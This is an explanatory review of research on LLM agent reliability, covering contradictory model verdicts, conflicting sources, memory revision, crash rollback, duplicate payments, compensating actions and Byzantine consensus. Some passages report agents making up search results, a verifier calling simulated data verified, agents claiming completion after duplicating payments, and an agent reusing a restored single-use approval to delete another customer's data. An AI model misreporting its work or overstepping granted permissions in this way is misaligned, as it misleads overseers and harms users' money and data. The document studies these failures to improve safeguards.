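In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2026), Allen, Chhikara and colleagues connected a language model to a prover for a related paraconsistent logic, using a method they first published in 2025. For each basic statement, the software prompts the model once to verify it and once to refute it. Each reply ends with a fixed phrase, such as "VERIFIED" or "CANNOT VERIFY", and the two phrases together determine which of the four values the statement gets. The software gives malformed replies a third mark, but none occurred in the tests.

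The software repeats each prompt and takes a majority vote. It then stores the value, so the same statement can't change from true to false during a proof.

The researchers tested the two prompts on 400 question-and-answer pairs from GPQA and 400 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The six models, three larger and three smaller, included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. For comparison, the researchers also tested a single prompt asking whether the answer was true or false. The table shows macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances misses against false alarms and gives right and wrong answers equal weight.

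| Questions | Models | One prompt | Two prompts | Share decided with two prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Larger | 0.633 | 0.699 | 58.9% |
| GPQA | Smaller | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50.4% |
| SimpleQA | Larger | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58.4% |
| SimpleQA | Smaller | 0.570 | 0.624 | 49.9% |

Using two prompts gave better scores than using one, but those scores covered only the items where the model supported one side and not the other, whereas the single-prompt scores covered every item, including the hard ones. A fairer comparison would also exclude the model's least certain answers to the single prompt. Using two prompts also took about twice as many tokens and nearly three times as long.

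The larger models both verified and refuted about 30% of the statements, and did neither for about 11%. These shares varied greatly between companies. In one test on SimpleQA, OpenAI's models did both for 59.0% of the statements and neither for about 0.1%, while Anthropic's did both for 19.6% and neither for 30.4%. Allen and colleagues interpret verifying and refuting the same statement as a real inconsistency in what the model has learned, but it may also reflect how readily a model produces whatever argument it is asked for.

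A small database about medicines contained 28 rules and 200 facts, and some of the rules were deliberately wrong. One false rule was that benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, are not addictive. The program combined this rule with the fact that Valium is a benzodiazepine and derived that Valium is not addictive. GPT-4o refuted that conclusion, so the program marked it as contradictory.

The program derived 712 new statements and found 92 contradictions, including one for each of the 25 opioids that the database implied were non-addictive. The contradictions did not spread to unrelated medicines. The run took almost 13 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the model. As the researchers acknowledge, the example is artificial, and a real database would have subtler mistakes.

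Allen and colleagues prove that the prover remains sound and complete when connected to the model. Soundness means every conclusion the prover reaches follows from its premises, and completeness means it can reach every conclusion that follows from them. Neither property guarantees that the premises are true. If the model verifies a false statement and fails to refute it, the prover treats the statement as plainly true, and the mistake remains for the rest of the proof because the value is stored.

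Even the best score in the table, 0.736, suggests that roughly a quarter of the definite verdicts were wrong. If a conclusion depends on five such verdicts and their errors are independent, all five will be right only about 24% of the time (0.75^5).

### Conflicting documents in the context

Most pipelines put the conflicting documents or memories into the prompt and leave the model to deal with them, instead of using a prover. Such conflicts are common. *Open domain question answering with conflicting contexts*, a 2025 study by Siyi Liu and others, found that searches returned contradictory evidence for 25% of questions, even when the questions were unambiguous.

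*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measured what models write when their sources contradict each other. Three models received passages from both sides of 100 disputed topics, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, and wrote a three-paragraph report on each topic. Another model then split each report into claims and compared every claim with every passage on that topic. A claim was in conflict if at least one passage supported it and at least one contradicted it. The table shows the share of claims in conflict under three sets of instructions.

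| Model | No mention of conflict | Told to hedge | Detailed rules for conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

About half the claims contradicted one of the supplied passages, whatever the instructions. But the measure may overcount conflicts in careful reports. If a model writes "A reports X, but B reports Y", the software may split the sentence into two one-sided claims and count both as conflicts. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is why the detailed rules did not help more.

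They also report that, on average, only about 15% of the relevant passages opposed each of GPT-5.4 Mini's claims, so most of the passages usually supported the model's claims. Like a majority vote among documents, this fails if many of them repeat the same mistake. In another test, a model first answered correctly that Singapore bans the import and sale of chewing gum but not chewing it. After a warning about conflicting evidence, it switched to the wrong answer because several official-looking pages supported that answer.

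Such warnings usually helped. In that test, four models answered two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, with ten web pages for each question. The software then showed each model the conflicts the software had found and asked for a new answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when the prompt only asked it to pay attention to the evidence. The warnings raised the other three models' accuracy by 1.0 to 2.4 percentage points.

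Among the questions with a detected conflict, Gemini corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4.1 mini corrected 16 of its 43 wrong answers and changed 8 of its 207 right answers to wrong ones. Each question had only two options, which makes correction easier because a model that abandons the wrong answer has to choose the right one.

Some pipelines resolve the conflict before the model writes anything. *ConflictRAG* (2026) compares several ways of doing this. One uses only the top-ranked passage, which hides any disagreement. Another detects contradictory pairs and answers from a consistent subset of the passages, much as Rescher and Manor proposed for logic.

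Some apparent contradictions don't require a system to choose between the claims. Two pages may give different populations for Cleveland, Wisconsin, because they date from different years. Adding the dates to the figures removes the conflict, whereas deleting one figure would lose correct information.

### Revising an agent's memory

A conflict in a prompt may disappear when the task ends, but one in long-term memory can affect every later task. Logicians have studied how to update a body of beliefs since the 1980s. Their standard theory, called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, requires a rational revision to include the new belief and to be consistent if that belief is logically possible. *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (2026) notes that the consistency requirement holds however badly the new belief clashes with the old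 ones.

AGM describes ideal belief sets, which contain everything that follows from them. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) contrasts these with belief bases, which are finite lists of only the basic beliefs. An agent's memory is closer to a belief base, but it often mixes basic facts with conclusions.

Suppose an agent's memory holds "the customer lives in Oslo" and "parcels to Oslo go by train". The agent concludes that this customer's parcels go by train and saves that as a separate note. When the customer moves to Bergen, the software replaces the address but leaves the note, which no longer has any support. The memory may not contain an explicit contradiction for a consistency check to find.

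AGM's preference for new information can also be dangerous for an agent, because a false message that arrives today would displace a correct record from last year. Retrieval software can have the opposite bias. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents* that an old summary can override fresh evidence because it matches the search more strongly. A ranking of sources like the one Roos uses would address both problems, provided the memory records where each item came from.

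Restoring full consistency may also be the wrong goal. In the paradox of the preface, an author believes every claim in a book but also reasonably believes that the book contains a mistake. An agent with 1,000 memories, each independently 99% likely to be true, is in the same position. It has good reason to believe each memory, but the chance that all of them are true is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that AGM can't handle such cases because it relies on classical logic. Researchers have adapted AGM's rules to paraconsistent logics, but Allen and colleagues say these versions still aim to restore consistency, whereas their own system accepts *both* as a legitimate value. They leave the connection between the two approaches to future work.

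Few studies seem to have measured how well agents' memories follow any of these rules. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on persistent agents and found more research on storing and retrieving information than on governing or repairing it.

### When an action forces a choice

Keeping a contradiction visible preserves information that may later settle it, including a minority report that is correct. It also lets a reader see that the matter is disputed. If the pipeline instead picks a side early and saves only that side, later steps receive no sign that the claim was disputed.

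But leaving both statements in the prompt doesn't guarantee the model will treat them as disputed. One step might reserve a delivery slot because the part is in stock, and the next might order a replacement because it isn't. Marking the statements as disputed, with their sources and dates, seems safer than relying on the model to detect the conflict. Liu and colleagues' detector has drawbacks too, though. It compares every claim with every document, and it still missed about 10% of conflicts in their tests with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

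Elvang-Gøransson and colleagues cite an observation by Dov Gabbay and Anthony Hunter that people often leave a contradiction unresolved if it doesn't directly affect what they are about to do. An agent could do the same by checking whether the contradictory statements call for different actions. If its records disagree about whether a customer lives in Oslo or Bergen, it can still email an invoice, but it needs to find out which city is correct before it ships a parcel.

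Even then, the agent can ask the customer instead of guessing. Suppose a misdirected parcel costs £40 and asking costs £2. Guessing is cheaper on average only if the chance of choosing the wrong address is below 2/40, or 5%. With two equally credible records, that chance is 50%, so the agent should ask. If it has to choose without asking, it can keep the rejected address marked as disputed and restore it if later evidence supports it.

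## What can an agent undo after its state has gone wrong?

When Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems in November 2026, they found none in which an agent's response fully removed the error from its state. Errors with effects outside the agent's own software should be harder still to undo. For example, an agent that has shipped a parcel to the wrong city must get the parcel back as well as correct its records.

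### Ninety-five failed runs

Most of the runs came from a public collection in which teams of agents try to answer difficult questions. A separate instance of Claude read each run in full and filled in a form with 38 fields, such as where the fault entered and whether anything in the run contradicted it. Nobody measured how well these labels match human judgement, but people had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. Claude placed the origin of the failure at the same step in 40 of them, earlier in 37 and later in 11. When Claude chose an earlier step, the plan or fact sheet usually contained the wrong assumption before any agent acted on it.

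Faults entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure came a median of 67% of the run later. In 42% of runs, the fault was a wrong decision made with adequate information. In 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it never performed.

In 88% of the runs that contained evidence against the error, no agent acted on that evidence. In 41 runs an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but continued as before. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

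An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs. Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or changing the plan. Four responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agents repeated the same loop in a different form. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out any run in which agents repaired their state and then succeeded.

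Some failures came from outside the agents. Wang and colleagues ran a plain text search, without a language model, over all 58 runs of the Magentic-One system in the collection. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had rejected a request from the coordinating agent and ended the run. In 25 of those, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. The collection's human annotators blamed another agent, mostly the web-browsing agent, for 21 of these 25 failures, so a developer who trusted their labels would try to repair the wrong component.

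### Going back to a checkpoint

The harness saves copies of its state, called checkpoints, as it runs so that rollback is possible. Rollback works best when someone notices the error soon.

Suppose a 100-step run follows the median figures, so the fault enters at step 18 and the failure becomes visible at step 85. A harness that saves a copy every ten steps and keeps the last three has copies from steps 60, 70 and 80, all of which contain the error. A copy from step 10 would be clean, but restoring it would discard 75 steps of work, including the correct parts.

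Wang and colleagues' annotations suggest that restoring the agents' state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, and a restored agent would have repeated it. In ten of these runs, a manager agent had given its team a garbled or substituted task, so the team never saw the real question. Nobody reran the tasks, so these figures are judgements about what would have happened.

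A checkpoint also can't detect failures, so a separate check has to trigger the rollback. According to the annotations, an independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored could have caught 74% of the failures.

In 92 of the runs, no agent changed anything in a shared or outside system, so the study can't show whether agents can reverse a payment or recall a parcel.

### Paying an invoice twice

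Suppose an agent has to pay a £400 invoice.

1. The harness saves a checkpoint in which the invoice is unpaid.
2. The model writes a payment request, and the harness sends it to the bank.
3. The bank transfers the money and replies.
4. The harness crashes before it records the reply.

When the harness restarts, it loads the checkpoint. The agent's state is internally consistent, but it no longer matches the bank's. The checkpoint lists the invoice as unpaid, so the model pays it again. This repeated step costs £400, unlike repeating a model call to get a better answer, which only uses computing time.

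Payment software attaches keys, such as reference numbers, to requests to prevent such repeats. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested whether these keys protect an agent that uses rollback. Their agent, a Qwen3 model running in Claude Code's software, sent $500 to a man named Bob through a simulated bank and then crashed. After the restore, the model generated a new reference number, and the bank paid Bob again. This happened in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one.

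An ordinary program would make the same mistake if it drew a new random number after a restore. Conventional software avoids this by saving the number first or by running exactly the same way each time. A language model can't be relied on to repeat itself exactly, since rounding differences can change its text even at temperature zero.

If Bob controls a service the agent calls, he can also exploit this weakness by crashing the agent after each payment and collecting several times. Rollback can also bring back a used permission. In another of Zheng and colleagues' tests, a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data reappeared after a restore, and the agent used it to delete another customer's. Both attempts succeeded when the server checked only the approval's signature. When the server kept a list of used approvals, it rejected every attempt.

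Zheng and colleagues also surveyed twelve frameworks for building agents and found reports of repeated or stale side effects for every one. Users reported that CrewAI resent emails, LangGraph reran tools when a session resumed, and n8n retries charged customers repeatedly. The survey lists at least 45 reports in total, and none of the frameworks ensured that an action happens exactly once. Because the reports are complaints and warnings, they show that the problem is widespread but not how often it occurs.

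### Repeats without a crash

An agent can also pay twice when its own software keeps running. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a task in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers. The first payment went through, but the payment service returned an error. In one attempt, the model checked its past payments before doing anything else. In another, it restarted the whole list and paid the first coworker twice. The extra $200 emptied the account, so the model charged the last payment to the user's card. The benchmark's automatic grader did not detect the duplicate because it checked only that each coworker had received a payment of $200.

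Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, measured how often such recoveries do harm when nobody has planted the fault. They used recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which agents write short programs. If a program crashes at its third action, the first two have already taken effect, and the agent usually rewrites the program and runs it again. Trofimov and Novikov sampled 200 crashes and confirmed from the databases that 145 had left work half done. In 30 of the 143 cases they could judge, the recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run. Adjusted for how they drew the sample, the rate is 24.6% (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%).

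In 20 of the 30 harmful recoveries, the agent repeated an action. In four it deleted data, for instance by emptying a shopping cart that had existed before the run, and in six it made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Almost all the confirmed cases involved the shopping app, and only nine of the 200 sampled crashes came from models released in 2026. The overall rate may therefore be quite different for current agents doing other work.

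### Making a repeat harmless

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an alarm for seven o'clock is idempotent, but paying £400 isn't. An idempotency key, such as the bank's reference number, makes a payment request safe to repeat. The server stores the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, the server returns that result without moving any money.

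The alternative is to check before retrying. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested both approaches on six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. The experiment covered 25,930 task runs and nine recent models, and Li planted faults such as lost replies and delayed requests.

When a payment had gone through and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models checked before retrying and duplicated the payment in 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for two weaker models. But when the original request was still on its way, the strongest models duplicated the payment in 56% of runs. When the network delivered one request twice, the figure was 74%, because the agent received an ordinary success message and had no reason to check.

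Li proves that checking can't solve the problem of delayed requests. Suppose an agent sends a payment request and gets no reply. The request may be lost, or it may be in a queue and go through in 90 seconds. If the agent checks the account after 30 seconds, it finds no payment in either case. If the request is lost, the agent has to send another to finish the job, but if the request is in the queue, the agent will pay twice by sending another. The agent can wait long enough to tell the cases apart only if it knows the maximum delay.

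The table shows how often agents completed the task with no action happening more than once, under a fixed delay of 90 seconds and under delays that varied between 40 seconds and two hours. Times are in simulated minutes. One row adds a "guard", extra software that attaches keys automatically and checks before a retry.

| Method | Fixed delay | Variable delay | Average time, variable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
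| No special handling | 39% | 34% | 2.8 |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | not tested | 84% | 49.9 |
| Services accept keys | 91% | 92% | 0.9 |
| Services accept keys, with guard | 93% | 94% | 1.5 |

Waiting works very well if the delay has a short, known limit. Otherwise, keys are faster and safer. Agents attached keys in 98% of runs when every service accepted them, and the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4% across all the faults.

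An agent's own report doesn't reliably show whether it has repeated an action. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. Transparent retries by the surrounding software cut the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. When a service offered no way to check whether an action had gone through, agents usually asked a person, and they duplicated the action in 13% of runs, compared with about 30% when they could check for themselves.

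### Who should choose the key?

A key prevents a duplicate only if both requests carry the same one. In Li's tests with delayed requests, agents reused the original key in 432 retries, and none produced a duplicate. In two other retries, the model made up a new key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries caused a duplicate payment or post. Most of the remaining duplicates occurred because the first attempt had no key.

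Trofimov and Novikov had less success when they required the model to label each operation with an identifier, in a pilot with 17 crashes and one small model, gpt-oss-20b. Harm did not measurably decrease, because the model gave the same operation a new identifier when it rewrote its program. The results may differ because the model was weaker, or because it was rewriting whole programs instead of repeating a single call. Reusing an identifier is harder after a rollback, even for a strong model, because the restore may have deleted the old one from its context.

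The harness can instead compute the key from the request. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) combines the agent's identity, the type of action, the content of the request and a rounded time into a short code. A code recomputed after a crash won't match the original if the model has reworded the payment note from "Invoice 1042" to "Payment for invoice 1042", or if the rounded time has changed.

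Ignoring such details has the opposite risk. If the key depends only on the payee and the amount, two genuine £400 invoices from the same supplier get the same key, and the second stays unpaid. Trofimov and Novikov calculated that, in their recorded runs, keys based on content would have matched every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how much detail the keys included. But in 30 of the confirmed cases, the keys would also have matched actions that the task required, such as putting a product back into a cart after emptying it.

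It seems safer for the harness to create one key for each intended action, save it before sending anything, and use it in place of any key the model supplies on a retry. Li suggests a version of this. The service also has to support these keys. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found that a protocol called ACP requires a key when software connects through its ordinary web interface, but not when an agent connects through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving models access to tools.

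Services also eventually delete old keys. A draft internet standard leaves the storage period to each server, as *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) points out, and does not explain how a client should keep its retries within that period. If a bank keeps keys for 24 hours and a crashed agent restarts after a weekend, the correct key no longer prevents a second payment.

### Recording the intention first

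Databases use a write-ahead log to recover from crashes. The log is a file in which the software records each action before taking it. In the invoice example, the harness would write "pay £400 for invoice 1042, key K7" to disk, send the request, and write "paid" when the bank replies. After a crash, the harness would read the log before the model does anything.

- **No entry for the payment.** The harness never sent the request, so the agent can start normally.
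- **An intention and a result.** The bank has paid, and the harness only has to update the agent's state.
- **An intention without a result.** The bank may or may not have paid. The harness can resend the saved request with key K7, without asking the model to write a new one.

If the bank doesn't accept keys, the last case is much harder. The system in *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) marks such an action as "unknown" and never repeats it automatically. It doesn't treat a timeout or a crash as proof that nothing happened. It can request a receipt from the service if the service offers one, and otherwise the action may have to wait for a person. Zhang does not claim that every action takes place exactly once, and restoring a checkpoint does not undo effects outside the system.

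*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that if a service run by another company lacks protection against repeated requests, a log kept by the agent can't supply it. However carefully the agent records its request, the receiving server still has to recognise a repeat.

Zheng and colleagues propose comparing requests by meaning. Their software would record each irreversible action outside the checkpoint. After a restore, a small language model would compare any new request with that record. If only the reference number had changed, the software would return the old result. If the recipient had changed, it would block the request until the agent explicitly started a new branch of work. They have not built the system yet, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes or be deliberately tricked.

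### Undoing one action with another

Preventing repeated actions doesn't help when the agent has to undo something it did once. Suppose it books a flight and a hotel for a trip and then finds that no car is available. A bank or airline won't keep a transaction open for hours while the agent works, so the bookings are already final.

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed dividing a long transaction into a chain of short ones, which they called a saga. Each short transaction has a compensating transaction that offsets it. For example, if the software has booked a flight and then a hotel but fails to book a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. It cancels in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

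*SagaLLM* (2025) brought this pattern to teams of language-model agents by pairing every operation with a compensating action. A language model plans the task in advance, writes the code to carry it out and finds the compensating actions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide each step as it goes and keeps recovery in separate, conventional software. RAC logs every tool call. When a call fails, it retries if the problem looks temporary, then looks for an alternative tool, and finally compensates all the completed actions in reverse order. Developers can specify the compensating action for each operation, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", or let a language model find it.

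Perera and colleagues tested both systems on three problems with failures that the prompt had not mentioned. They compared the systems with an ordinary LangGraph agent and with the same agent given recovery instructions. The table shows successful runs out of three, using Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Problem | Ordinary agent | With instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
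| Machines break down permanently | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Third of three flight bookings fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With a stronger model, GPT-5.4, RAC again solved the two machine problems every time, and so did the ordinary agent with instructions. None of the four approaches completed the flight bookings in any of three runs. Three runs per problem are too few to rank the systems with confidence. The comparison may also be unfair to SagaLLM, because its published code did not run and Perera and colleagues had to modify it. On easier customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark, RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded in at least 97% of runs.

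SagaLLM's weakness in these tests was that an unexpected failure could make it start planning again. In one run without a spending limit, it went through ten rounds of planning and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up.

RAC's guarantee depends on several assumptions, including that a tool has no side effects if RAC can't find a compensation for it. This avoids stopping the agent every time it prints a line of text, but it also treats sending an email as harmless. RAC compensates every action, even if cancelling only a hotel booking would have been enough. Its automatic retry could also pay an invoice twice if the bank's reply timed out after the money had moved and the request had no idempotency key.

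Compensations can also fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* treats each one as a separate operation that needs its own permissions. If each compensation has a 95% chance of working and failures are independent, ten compensations will all succeed only about 60% of the time. When one fails, RAC stops and reports the problem to the user.

### Actions without an undo

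Some actions have no real compensation. An apology doesn't make a recipient forget a confidential email, and a refund doesn't reverse the overdraft fee that a double payment caused. Li therefore counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate.

Some systems therefore delay irreversible actions until they have checked the rest of the task. *Janus* (2026) describes two such systems, Atomix and Cordon. Atomix undoes reversible actions by running compensating ones, and holds back irreversible actions. Cordon queues outside actions and checks the whole task before releasing them. Both systems were tested under milder conditions than a real crash. Atomix's developers interrupted it at chosen points within a single process, while Cordon's developers rolled it back and checked whether it could resume.

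Delaying an action can also block the task, because a later step may need the action's result. An agent can leave a thank-you email until the end, but it has to pay a deposit earlier if the seller's confirmation determines what it does next.

*Agentic Transaction* (2026) sets a more ambitious standard, requiring a task either to satisfy all its conditions or to leave no invalid side effects. An agent can guarantee this only if every action it might take can be reversed or postponed. Even ordinary rollback seems uncommon, and Ding and colleagues call it "the rarest capability" in their survey of persistent agents.

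None of these methods can detect that a payment was a mistake. Suppose the agent misreads the invoice as £4,000. The key prevents a second payment, the log survives the crash, and the supplier receives £4,000 exactly once. Even if someone notices and the supplier returns the money, an agent restored to the start of the task will read the same invoice with the same model and may misread it again.

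The restored agent needs information it didn't have the first time. RAC adds to the model's context a summary of what failed and what RAC reversed, which gives the model a reason to act differently. Trofimov and Novikov cite an experiment showing that such records have to be accurate. A receipt reporting success helped agents when the action had taken effect and hurt them when it had not. Agents may not use even an accurate record, as happened in most of the failed runs where they already had the evidence against their error.

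## Can a group of agents agree when some are faulty?

An agent with an accurate record of its own work can still be misled by other agents. Suppose a payment agent tells the booking agent that a deposit has gone through but tells the accounting agent that it has failed. Both agents respond sensibly to the message they received, but the group now has conflicting information about the deposit. Engineers call a fault Byzantine if the faulty part may do anything, including sending conflicting messages to different members of the group.

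The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease described faulty computers as treacherous generals. Lamport later said he thought the problem deserved more attention and that a story was the best way to get it.

### Why three are too few

An army surrounds a city, and its generals can communicate only by messenger. One of them, the commander, sends an order to the others, the lieutenants. Any of them may be a traitor. A solution has to meet two conditions:

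1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

With three generals, one of them a traitor, no solution exists. Suppose the commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 claims the commander told him to retreat. Lieutenant 2 may be lying, in which case the second condition requires Lieutenant 1 to attack. Or the commander may have sent two different orders. Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases, so he has to attack in both.

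By the same reasoning, a lieutenant ordered to retreat must retreat, whatever the other lieutenant reports. So if a traitorous commander orders one loyal lieutenant to attack and the other to retreat, each follows his own order, which breaks the first condition.

In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f traitors. For example, six generals can't handle two traitors. If they could, three generals could each play the parts of two of the six. A single traitor among the three would control only two parts, so the three could use the six-general method to handle one traitor, which is impossible.

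Four generals can handle one traitor by adding a round of messages. Each lieutenant passes the commander's order on to the other two, then follows the majority of the three orders he hears. If Lieutenant 3 is the traitor and the order was to attack, each loyal lieutenant hears "attack" at least twice. If the commander is the traitor and sends "attack", "attack" and "retreat", the lieutenants relay these honestly, so all three hear the same set of orders and attack.

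Larger groups with f traitors need f + 1 rounds, and the number of messages grows quickly. The last round alone takes 120 messages for seven members with two traitors and 3,024 for ten members with three.

Signatures that nobody can forge remove the need for 3f + 1 members. Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent an order from a loyal commander. If a treacherous commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants see both when they exchange messages, and all apply the same fixed rule, such as retreating when orders conflict. A company that runs all its agents in one harness can get a similar effect by posting every message to a shared log, though the system then depends on the harness not failing.

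### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Neither condition requires the order to be good. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor may supply meaningless values, and that a solution to the generals' problem only ensures that every processor uses the same values.

"The Byzantine Generals Problem" suggests choosing a sensible plan by a majority vote of the generals' opinions. A few traitors can then change the result only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, "in which case neither decision could be called bad". This is reasonable for a close military judgement, but not for a question with one right answer. Suppose two of seven agents are faulty. Three honest agents have the right answer, two have made the same mistake, and the faulty pair supports the mistake. The group has the required 3f + 1 members, yet all its honest members accept the wrong answer by four votes to three.

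The bound assumes that no more than f members are faulty at once, but not that they fail independently. Copies of one language model have correlated failures, so seven of them can all misread the same question and exceed that limit.

### Groups that never finish

A loyal general follows the procedure exactly, but a language model asked to cooperate has to work out what to do. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether such agents can agree on a number when none of them has a preference for any particular number.

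Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, all agents send each other a proposal with a short justification and then vote on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if its honest agents all hold the same number and one of them started with it.

Only 41.6% of 600 runs without faulty agents succeeded, and most of the failures ran out of time. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Merely mentioning that faulty agents might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. An ordinary program could succeed in one round every time by choosing the lowest number proposed.

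Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four faulty agents to eight honest ones. Even one faulty agent sharply reduced the success rate, although it couldn't send different messages to different agents, which is what makes the generals' problem hard. The groups usually failed to settle on any number, which engineers call a loss of liveness, and rarely settled on an invalid one. The stopping rule contributed to this because a group of 12 with four faulty agents needs eight votes to stop, so the game can run to the limit unless every honest agent votes to end it.

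In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game with 15 honest agents based on a small Llama model. The classical bound allows up to seven faulty agents alongside these 15. In one set of ten runs per condition, the honest agents agreed in seven runs when there were no faulty agents, one run when there were two, and three runs when there were four. The theory guarantees that a suitable procedure exists but not that a prompted model will follow it, so these results don't contradict it.

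Agreement became much more reliable when conventional software filtered the proposals before the model received them. If up to f agents may be faulty, the software removes the f lowest and f highest numbers. For example, if seven agents propose 0, 20, 22, 23, 25, 26 and 49, and two are faulty, the filter leaves 22, 23 and 25. A faulty proposal can survive only if it lies within the range of the honest ones.

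With the filter, the honest agents agreed in all ten runs with two faulty agents and all ten with four. They also agreed in all ten runs when the software assumed six faulty agents and there were none, compared with six of ten without the filter. Assuming six faulty agents, the filter leaves only two or three of the 15 numbers, so the software determines much of the result.

The filter kept working with more than seven faulty agents. Anand and Pappas explain that their faulty agents pushed towards the ends of the scale, where the filter removes them. Beyond the bound, *some* adversary can prevent agreement, but others may fail, so an experiment that succeeds with too many faulty agents doesn't refute the bound.

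### Six faulty agents out of seven

In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report good performance with six of seven agents faulty (85.7%), where the classical limit is two. Their method, CP-WBFT, gives more influence to confident agents. Each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, so an answer held by one agent at 0.95 is chosen over an answer held by six at 0.90.

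The "faulty" agents were weaker models that had ordinary prompts and were not told to lie. In one version, GPT-4o mini was the honest agent and six copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo were the faulty ones. On school mathematics, the seven agents were right 70% of the time before they exchanged any messages, so the faulty ones must have been right at least 65% of the time, even if the honest agent was always right. In the scripted groups used for comparison, the faulty agents were always wrong, which made the task harder.

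In this version, each model had to state its confidence. A fully connected group using this method got nine of ten mathematics questions right, but only three of ten on a safety test. That test includes harmless questions that may look risky, such as a request for Minnie Mouse's home address.

The perfect scores came from another version, which compared Llama 3.1 with six copies of the older Llama 3. A classifier read each model's activations and estimated whether its answer was right. The classifier was trained on examples labelled as right or wrong answers, and it was about 85% accurate on mathematics. A malicious agent could not be relied on to run the classifier on itself and report the result honestly.

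Zheng, Chen and colleagues used ten questions per task, chosen because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one did badly. The six copies of Llama 3 shared their weights and random seed, so they probably gave much the same wrong answer. The method therefore had to choose between roughly two answers for each question. Ten successes in ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, even for questions of this kind.

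The main score measured only whether the group's chosen answer was right. When the agents communicated through a weak model at the centre of a star-shaped network, the group got all ten mathematics questions right, but on average only two of the seven agents ended up with the right answer.

None of this tests the classical bound. With six traitors among seven generals, the one loyal general has no other loyal general to agree with. Lamport and colleagues call the problem vacuous in such cases. CP-WBFT instead addresses how to recognise the one good answer in a group.

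### Scoring the neighbours

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tests CP-WBFT against an adversary that sends poor answers and always reports a confidence of 1.0. The paper also proposes Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), in which each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself instead of using the confidence they report. The agent discards up to F answers that score lower than its own, then rewrites its answer using the rest.

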